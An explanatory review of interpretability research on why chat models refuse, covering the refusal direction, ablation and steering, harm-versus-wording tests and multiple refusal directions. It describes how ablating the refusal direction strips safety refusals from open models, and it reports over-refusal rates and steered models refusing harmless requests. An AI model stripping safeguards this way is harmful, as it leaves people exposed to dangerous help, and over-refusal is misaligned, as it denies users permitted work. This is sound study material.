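# What makes a language model refuse: mechanistic evidence on harm and surface form

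## How chat models refuse and how refusal is studied from inside

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. Part of that training teaches the model to decline some requests. For example, it will usually decline to help with a burglary or a poisoning, often with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Here, refusal means any response in which the model declines to do what the user asked, and over-refusal means refusal of a harmless request.

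Over-refusal is common, and how common depends a great deal on the model. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave eight open models harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, in 60 languages. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT refused about 3% of them and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B about 32%. (The true rates may be lower: when safety experts checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.)

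Mistakes of this kind have two possible explanations. The harm in a request may trigger refusal, and the model sometimes misjudges that harm. Or the trigger may be the request's surface form, meaning its vocabulary, grammar, style and format rather than what it asks for. A model's outward behaviour often fits both explanations, so researchers have turned to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

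### How developers train refusal

A language model first learns to continue text. The developer then fine-tunes it on example conversations, adjusting its weights so that the example replies become more probable. For safety, many of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, lists its training data in unusual detail. Of the roughly 2.27 million prompts used to fine-tune its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 90,000, or 4%, came from three safety collections. The model then went through preference tuning, in which it learned to favour the better of two replies to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded good replies.

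Safety training needs more than harmful prompts paired with refusals, because a model that refused everything would fit that data perfectly. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts after safety training on harmful prompts alone. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks reduced this to 14–17%.

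Neuwinger and colleagues produce harmful and harmless prompts from the same template. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with a labelled slot, such as "illicit substance". It then fills the slot once with something dangerous and once with something innocent, so the two prompts have nearly the same phrasing but ask for very different things.

### One prompt on its way through the model

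*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) prints the question "Can you teach me how to play soccer?" in the full chat format of the Qwen models. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and wraps them in a fixed format. A short system message and a marker that opens the user's turn come before the question. A marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn come after it. The tokens between the user's message and the model's reply are called template tokens. They are useful for studying the model's internal state because they are identical for every prompt. If the system message is also the same, any difference in the internal state at those positions must come from what the user wrote.

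The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer reads the current vector and adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next, at token position $i$, as

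$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The first term added, attention, brings in information from other positions. The second, a small network called an MLP, transforms what is already at the position. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention reaches only the current token and earlier ones, so at "teach" the model has no access to "soccer". The model first has access to the whole question at the last token of the instruction, and the template tokens then give it a few more positions to process the question before it must answer.

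The model uses the vector at the last template token to compute a probability for every possible first output token. "Sure" might get most of the probability, or "I" might. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again for the next. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls the first few tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens" because the effect of safety training shows most strongly in their probabilities. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the template tokens just before the reply, which open the assistant's turn, carry a strong signal of whether the text so far is harmful. Most experiments on refusal read or alter the model somewhere between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply.

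### Directions, probes and interventions

The activations at one position in the residual stream are numbers that together define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. Much of the research assumes that some concepts correspond to directions, so that how far an activation extends along the arrow (its projection) measures how strongly the concept is present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

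The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over one set of prompts, average them over another, and subtract. This method is called difference in means. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the second number, which does not separate the two sets, drops out. Arditi and colleagues computed this difference for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template token, and kept the candidate that worked best in tests. They call it the refusal direction because removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them.

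Removing a direction is called ablation. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one, the operation is

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

which sets the projection to zero and leaves the rest alone. In the toy example, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). Note that it does not become (1, 1), the harmless average. Ablation erases a quantity; it does not put back the value that a harmless prompt would have had.

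Adding a direction is called steering, $x' = x + r$, sometimes with a multiplier on $r$ to set the strength. In the toy example, steering moves the harmless average (1, 1) to the harmful average (3, 1). Arditi and colleagues tested steering on Google's Gemma 7B with a request for three physical benefits of yoga. The model ordinarily lists them, but with the refusal direction added, it declined and said that yoga can be dangerous.

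A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless. It doesn't change the model. In the toy example, the rule "first number above 2" could serve as a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews criticisms of the method. One standard precaution is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy reflects the power of the classifier more than the content of the activations.

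Difference in means and probes require the researcher to pick a concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. For a question about killing a Python process, researchers might hope to see one feature for programming and another for the verb "kill" become active, while thousands of others stay at zero. The reconstruction is imperfect, and researchers name a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it, so the name is a guess until ablation or steering confirms it.

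### Harm or surface form

In ordinary data, harm and surface form go together. Harmful requests tend to mention weapons, drugs or crimes, and requests for recipes mostly do not. The usual research datasets have the same pattern. Their harmful prompts often come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, and the two differ in style as well as content. A model that refuses nearly all AdvBench prompts and answers nearly all Alpaca prompts may have learned to detect either harm or the usual wording of harmful requests, since training on such data would have rewarded both equally.

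*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set designed to separate harm from surface form. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as figures of speech and questions about video games or history. The best-known example is a question about how to "kill a Python process", which in programming means stopping a running program. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person.

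When Röttger and colleagues ran the test in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. They attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting". A model could learn to refuse any prompt containing a word like "killing" if such words appeared almost only in unsafe examples during safety training. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data. They also found that removing Llama 2's system prompt, without changing its weights, cut full refusals from 38% to 14%. The questions were the same, so the refusals must have depended on more than a fixed list of words.

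Researchers still use XSTest. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give one fixed refusal to harmful prompts refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 76% of its unsafe ones. But XSTest is narrow because its prompts are all single English sentences, and *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between XSTest results and a newer measure of over-refusal. Counting refusals can also be error-prone. Many studies search replies for stock phrases, and when Röttger and colleagues used this method, it counted a helpful answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with condolences.

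XSTest's safe prompts supply one cell of a four-cell test, which crosses harm with alarming wording:

| Request | Example | If harm triggers refusal | If wording triggers refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | How do I kill a person? | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, plain words | How can I move my neighbour's savings into my account without her noticing? | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, alarming words | How do I kill a Python process? | Answers | Refuses |
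| Harmless, plain words | Can you teach me how to play soccer? | Answers | Answers |

Both hypotheses make the same predictions for the top and bottom rows, which cover most ordinary data, and differ only in the middle two. A model may respond to both harm and wording, in which case its refusal rates in the middle rows fall between the two predictions, and the useful result is the relative size of the two effects.

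It is hard to find comparable prompts for every cell. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that harm influences refusal more than alarming words do. Kwon took the prompts for both harmful cells from AdvBench, which keeps the source constant, and sorted them by a list of alarming words fixed in advance. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and Alpaca, which differ in more than alarming words, so Kwon treats the gap between them as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The test also fails if a model refuses every harmful prompt, because alarming words then cannot raise the refusal rate, whether or not they matter. Kwon therefore repeated it on a model that refuses less consistently.

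Researchers can avoid the problem of mismatched sources by using matched prompts, which vary either harm or form while keeping the other the same, but no set of pairs holds everything fixed. The XSTest pair keeps the verb "kill" and changes its object, so a model with a rule about "kill" followed by "person" would pass without detecting harm itself. The templates of Neuwinger and colleagues keep the grammar and swap the harm-bearing words, so they can show that sentence structure alone does not cause a refusal, but they cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from that of harm.

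### What can be read, what the model uses, what decides

If a probe can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones almost without error, even on well-matched pairs, then harm can be read from the model's activations. Showing that the model refuses because it has recognised the harm also requires evidence that the model uses this information and that the information determines whether it refuses.

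A probe can show that a property is readable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Models carry plenty of information that plays no part in the task. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

To show that a model uses information found in its activations, a researcher has to intervene by ablating the information, or replacing it with the corresponding part of the activation from another prompt (activation patching), and see whether the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe detects with what the model uses, in an experiment on truth instead of refusal. They had Gemma-2-9B judge statements true or false under an instruction to deceive, and split a truth probe into sparse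 autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. An accurate probe can therefore depend largely on features that have little effect on the model's answers.

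If ablating information changes the model's output, that is evidence that the model uses it. The model may still use the information even when the output stays the same because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy elsewhere can maintain the behaviour.

If the information decides refusal, rather than just having some effect on the output, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests it would otherwise answer. A random direction of the same size should do neither, and the model's other behavior should stay the same. Even then, steering can disturb several features at once or produce refusal by a route the model does not normally take, and finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that it is the only one.

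Showing that a direction controls refusal does not show what it represents. The difference in means between AdvBench and Alpaca reflects every average difference between the two collections, including harm, vocabulary and tone, so a direction obtained this way could control refusal completely and still respond to how a request sounds. Settling this requires both kinds of experiment on the same direction. Interventions can establish that refusal depends on it, and prompts from the two middle rows of the table can show what activates it.

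## The refusal direction

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post from April 2024, reports the discovery of the refusal direction. The researchers first looked for a circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads that together produce a refusal. Activation patching gave them a rough outline of such a circuit but little insight into how refusal works, so they turned to a simpler hypothesis. Requests as different as bomb-making and phishing might all produce one shared feature in the residual stream, and the model might refuse whenever that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and injecting it should make the model refuse innocent requests.

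### Finding the direction

In the paper that followed, Arditi and colleagues tested this with harmful prompts from AdvBench and three similar collections, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute the averages and another 32 of each to choose among candidate directions. They kept only harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse and harmless prompts that it tended to answer. The two sets therefore differ in harm, in style and in whether the model refuses.

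With $\mu_i^{(l)}$ for the average activation on the harmful prompts at layer $l$ and template token $i$, and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ for the average on the harmless ones, the difference in means is

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

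They could have used the direction learned by a classifier trained on the two sets, but such a direction sometimes has little effect on a model's behavior, even when it separates the examples well. A classifier is trained to find the boundary that best separates its examples, and it may tilt that boundary to cancel out other features that vary in the data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested both methods in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, using true and false statements about cities to find the directions. They then added each direction while the model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference in means moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements, while the classifier's direction moved them only 13% of the way.

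A model with 32 layers and five template tokens yields 160 candidate directions. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues needed a quick measure of refusal. Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so the researchers added up the probability $P$ of those tokens at the start of the reply and took the log odds:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

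The score is zero when the model is as likely as not to open with one of these tokens. (It is a rough measure, since "I can do that!" also starts with "I".)

They ablated each candidate and looked for the one that most lowered the score on the harmful validation prompts. Adding the candidate on harmless prompts also had to push the average score above zero. Removing it could not change the model's ordinary behaviour much, so they set a limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction that close to the output might work simply by preventing the model from producing the word "I", which would reveal little about how the model comes to refuse.

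The procedure keeps whichever qualifying candidate suppresses refusal best, whatever that candidate represents.

### Removing it and adding it

The researchers applied the ablation formula at every layer and every token position, because a later layer could write the direction back if they removed it at only one. One layer is enough for steering, so they added the difference only at the layer where they had found it, at all token positions.

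Arditi and colleagues ran both experiments on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful test prompts came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 instructions in ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. In every model, they found a direction whose removal largely stopped refusals. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused 95% of harmful instructions before ablation and 1% after. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They also had a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each reply was harmful, because ablation might have removed only the apology and left an evasive answer.

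The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but they tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

Ablation does so little damage because most harmless prompts already have a projection close to zero on the refusal direction, so setting it to zero hardly changes them. For the same reason, ablation leaves a harmful prompt roughly where a harmless one would be along that direction, which the formula alone does not guarantee.

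*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tested whether removing random directions from Qwen3 models also reduces refusal. Ablating up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. In the smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, random ablations raised the rate of harmful compliance from 22% to 45%, while ablating the difference in means raised it to 80%. Part of the effect in very small models may therefore come from general damage to the model.

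The harmless instructions in the experiment came from Alpaca. Adding the direction made models refuse requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". The strength of the effect varies by model. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) chose directions by comparing activations instead of first tokens, and added them on 512 harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B refused nearly all of the prompts, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B refused only about 70%. Gemma 2 27B refused about 2%, but it refused 76% under a variant that first replaces the prompt's own value along the direction with the harmless average and then adds the direction. So when plain addition fails, the cause may be the intervention rather than the lack of a suitable direction.

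*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* credits earlier work by Zou and colleagues with steering a model toward refusal. In 2023, they added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. They did not report the reverse experiment, in which removing a direction stops refusals. Not every direction associated with refusal can be used this way. Rimsky and colleagues extracted one from multiple-choice answers, and it changed which option the model picked but did not stop the model from refusing in ordinary replies.

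Together, the two interventions are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal in the models Arditi and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether this is the only such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 directions that produce refusals of different styles, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that removing such directions leaves more refusals in some newer models than in their predecessors.

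### A direction that mixes harm and form

Because the direction reflects every average difference between AdvBench and Alpaca, it also reflects differences in wording. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench overuses phrases with openly sinister connotations, such as "without getting caught". It is also repetitive. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of its 520 prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. This repetition increases the effect of wording on the direction, because quirks of phrasing partly cancel out when averaged over varied prompts, but phrasing that most of the prompts share does not.

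Researchers still use this contrast. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) took 450 prompts from each collection, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) took 128 from each for training and followed the selection rule described above. *False Sense of Security* (2025) gives reason to worry about the contrast, because it found that classifiers trained on this kind of data mainly learn instruction patterns and trigger words.

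An invented example shows what such a contrast can produce. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, one for the harm in a request and one for how alarming its form is. Harmless requests have a harm value of 0 and harmful ones a value of 1. Plain wording has a form value of 0.3 and alarming wording a value of 0.9. In the data used to find the direction, every harmful prompt is alarming and every harmless prompt is plain, so the averages are (1.0, 0.9) and (0.0, 0.3). The difference is

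$$r = (1.0,\ 0.9) - (0.0,\ 0.3) = (1.0,\ 0.6),$$

which has length $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1.17$. The midpoint between the two averages is $m = (0.5,\ 0.6)$. To score a prompt, measure how far it lies from the midpoint along the direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{r \cdot (x - m)}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

For a harmful prompt in plain wording, at (1.0, 0.3), this gives $(0.5 \times 1.0 - 0.3 \times 0.6)/1.17 \approx 0.27$. The four kinds of prompt score as follows:

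| Request | Harm, form | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | (1.0, 0.9) | +0.58 |
| Harmful, plain words | (1.0, 0.3) | +0.27 |
| Harmless, alarming words | (0.0, 0.9) | −0.27 |
| Harmless, plain words | (0.0, 0.3) | −0.58 |

The refusal direction responds to both harm and alarming wording. Changing a request from harmless to harmful raises its score by 0.86, and changing its wording from plain to alarming raises it by 0.31, whatever the request asks for. Both harmful prompts still score above zero and both harmless ones below it, so a test of the direction as a harm detector would find it perfectly accurate, even on the two kinds of prompt that were missing from the data.

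The mixture matters when the model's refusal threshold is not zero. A model that refuses requests above −0.3 would refuse the question about killing a Python process, which scores −0.27. A model that refuses only above +0.3 would help to empty the neighbour's savings account, because that request contains no alarming words and scores only +0.27. The same direction can therefore cause both over-refusal and failure to refuse.

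Each feature's contribution is the square of the gap between its two averages, divided by the length of $r$. The squared gap is $1.0^2$ for harm and $0.6^2$ for form. If the gap in form had been larger than the gap in harm, the harmless alarming prompt would have scored above the harmful plain one. In a real model, nobody knows these gaps in advance. The direction could be almost entirely about harm or almost entirely about form, and either way it would separate AdvBench from Alpaca very well.

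### Why steering leaves its meaning open

In this example, the question about learning to play soccer starts at (0.0, 0.3). Steering adds the direction and moves it to (1.0, 0.9), the position of the average harmful prompt. The later layers receive only the activations, which now match those of a prompt that the model refuses, so the model refuses even though the question is still harmless. But steering raised both the harm value and the form value, so the refusal could be a response to either.

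Three hypothetical models refuse under different conditions: one when the harm value is above 0.5, one when the form value is above 0.6, and one when the mixed score is above zero. All three refuse the steered soccer question. Ablation moves the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt to the same point, about (−0.13, 0.22), where all three models answer. So neither experiment would distinguish a model that responds only to harm from one that responds only to wording. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need a harmful request in plain words or a harmless one in alarming words.

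Something similar happened in a real experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who computed a direction from likely and unlikely text instead of true and false statements. The direction detected truth worse than chance on some datasets, but adding it to LLaMA-2-13B moved the model's judgments of false statements 70% of the way to its judgments of true ones. They suggest that this worked because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the statements they tested. A direction derived from one property can evidently control a model's judgments about another property that is correlated with it.

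The text of an induced refusal is weak evidence of whether the model had an internal signal of harm. When Gemma 7B's output described a list of machine-learning books as potentially harmful, it may have reflected such a signal. But a model that has learned refusals together with their usual justifications might produce the same text whatever caused the refusal.

Base models, which have had no chat or safety training, offer a better clue. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and measured how strongly the corresponding base models expressed them. Harmful and harmless prompts differed along these directions there too, in much the same way. The direction therefore cannot represent only a decision to refuse that safety training created. It must also carry some difference between the prompts themselves that the model already represented, and safety training seems to have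 put that representation to a new use. Whether the difference lies in harm or in wording, this experiment cannot show, because the prompts still differed in both. (Later researchers identified a separate harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction.)

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes the name "refusal direction" as a convenience and allows that the direction may represent "harm", "danger" or something that nobody can interpret. The researchers also did not know how the model computes the direction from the text of a prompt.

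One remedy is to pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their form. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that a difference in means on paired data cancels whatever the members of each pair have in common. In the invented example, alarming harmless prompts would average (0.0, 0.9), and the difference would be (1.0, 0.0), which is harm alone. Matching may work less well on real activations. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) matched harmless prompts to harmful ones by topic in a 2-billion-parameter model. The difference shrank about tenfold, and the resulting directions hardly affected refusal.

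## Whether refusal uses one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off in many models, but they did not show that it is the only direction that can. Later researchers looked for others by searching for any direction with the same effects and by comparing refusals given for different reasons.

### Searching by effect

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, required a direction to pass the ablation and steering tests and to make refusal steadily more likely as its strength increases. They turned these requirements into a loss, a number that falls as a direction $r$ comes closer to meeting them:

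$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The ablation term is high if the model still refuses harmful prompts with $r$ ablated, and the addition term is high if it still answers harmless prompts with $r$ added. The retain term is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without the ablation. The $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. The search starts from a random direction and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss, without changing the model's weights. The directions it found controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, and ablating them lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less.

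The researchers then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. A cone is the set of directions that can be made by mixing some basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in amounts that are never negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

Here the $\lambda$s are the amounts of each vector. They can't be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal. With two perpendicular basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the samples had little effect, especially in small models.

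A five-dimensional cone could reflect fewer than five mechanisms. Suppose a model had a single control direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but adding either one to an activation raises its projection on the control direction by 0.71. Ablating either one from an activation that lies along the control direction halves that projection, which might be enough to stop a refusal. Both vectors, and any mixture of them, could therefore pass the tests.

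### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

To rule out this kind of overlap, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a refusal direction $r$ perpendicular to the difference in means $v$. If $v$ has length one and $r^{\top}v = 0$, ablating $v$ leaves the projection on $r$ unchanged:

$$r^{\top}(x - v v^{\top} x) = r^{\top}x.$$

But this only holds at the point where the ablation happens. A later layer may respond to $v$ by writing $r$ into the residual stream, in which case ablating $v$ makes that layer write less of $r$. On 128 harmful instructions, the researchers found that ablating the new direction weakened the old one in later layers, and vice versa. Two perpendicular directions can therefore be parts of the same mechanism.

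They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which uses cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged, at every layer examined. The researchers added a penalty for violating this condition and still found several refusal directions, though the effect tended to weaken with each new one. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed refusal more, and four or more outdid the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. The independent directions therefore seem to make separate contributions to refusal. (Wollschläger and colleagues note that Pan and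 colleagues found multiple independent refusal directions at about the same time.)

They also confirmed that changes to a prompt's text could weaken one of the independent directions, so inputs do reach that part of activation space. However, they trained every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. The search was therefore poorly suited to finding different kinds of refusal, though it could find several ways to produce the same kind.

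### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as a question about a missing attachment or about what the model had for breakfast. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of prompts. Six involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve things the model cannot do or be, two involve incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one comes from XSTest. For each category, the researchers computed the difference in means at a template token between 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

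In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error cannot explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. The safety and policy directions were generally closer to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

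Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing prompts that called for refusal and over-refusing harmless ones. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both kinds of prompt. Any sufficiently strong push toward refusal would do this, so intermediate strengths are more informative. At strength 30, the direction for help with crimes produced 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal. The direction for "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person, needed strength 60 to reach 100% and 66%.

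The directions also differed in the kind of refusal they produced. When the researchers steered Gemma along the humanizing direction on 25 harmful prompts, all its refusals were about being an AI or lacking some ability. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals were about the prompt being unclear. The type of refusal matched the direction less closely in Llama 3 8B, where the humanizing direction most often produced refusals about safety.

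Ablation showed that the categories were only partly separate. The researchers removed one safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested the model on 47 prompts per category that it had previously refused. Refusal fell to 15% or less in the safety and policy categories and on XSTest, but 34–45% of refusals remained in the other four. So most of the non-safety refusals also depended on the safety direction, but a substantial minority did not. Refusal rates after ablation ranged from 11% to 49% in Llama and Qwen, but those figures are harder to interpret because the prompts had been chosen because Gemma refused them.

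### Shared features and specific ones

The explanation in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is that all the directions draw on a common core of sparse autoencoder features, plus others specific to one or a few categories. Suppose that the directions for two categories are

$$d_A = c + a, \qquad d_B = c + b,$$

where $c$ is the shared core, $a$ and $b$ are the specific parts, and all three are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine similarity of $d_A$ and $d_B$ is then exactly 0.5. Steering along either one adds the same amount of $c$, which makes the model refuse, while $a$ or $b$ affects how it words the refusal.

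However, a cosine similarity of about 0.5 is weak evidence for this account. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as their baseline. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless pool were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then meet at 60 degrees and have a similarity of 0.5, even if the categories shared nothing except their difference from the harmless prompts.

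The features provide better evidence. For each category, the researchers ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. Any two categories shared at least 73% of their top 1,000 features, although the lists are so long that many of these features may have little to do with refusal. The researchers also averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features for each category. Steering Gemma with these averages raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had much weaker effects.

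The meaning of the shared features is less clear. A language model labelled them from the prompts that activated them most, and it gave some of them a harm-related label on one dataset and a label about missing abilities on another. A feature that responds to requests for malware and also to requests to transcribe a missing recording is unlikely to be a harm detector. It may represent something more general, such as "this is a request to decline".

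### Changing the wording of a refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma 2 9B refuses requests for harmful information and requests to reveal its own instructions. For each kind of request, they trained a linear classifier to separate the prompts from ordinary factual questions. The directions the two classifiers learned had a cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. However, they used only ten prompts of each kind, and in a space of 3,584 dimensions a classifier can separate so few examples perfectly whatever they contain, so the angle means little without interventions.

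They ablated the 250 sparse autoencoder features most associated with each kind of prompt:

| Ablated features | Refusal of harmful prompts | Refusal of questions about the model's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm-related | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Each ablation mainly affected its own category, and ablating random features had no effect. But the fall to 35% overstates how much the model's behaviour changed. According to a language model that judged the same replies, many refusals had become evasive answers, and the tested model disclosed little more than before.

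In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts while the model answered ten questions about its instructions. The rate of harm and safety terms rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. Part of the increase reflects more formulaic phrasing, because the word list included refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but where it had previously described itself as a language model, it now declined to provide anything "that could be used to harm others", even though the questions were no more harmful than before. The effect also appeared in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, but was smaller.

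The model already refused these questions, so a push toward refusal could hardly have raised the refusal rate. The steady rate therefore does not show that this direction affects only wording. On ordinary questions, activating the harm-related features caused 8 refusals out of 50, including one in which the model described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous. The same internal signal can apparently contribute both to a refusal and to the reason the model gives for it.

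### One control with several routes into it

These results are compatible with the single-direction result if different kinds of prompt activate different features that all contribute to a shared signal, which later layers turn into a refusal. Changing the shared signal would then control refusal for every kind of prompt, while removing the features for one kind would leave the model able to refuse the others.

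*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more brought little improvement. Several quite different directions worked about equally well. But when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions could not reliably control its refusals. The single-direction result may therefore apply to safety refusals but not to refusal in general.

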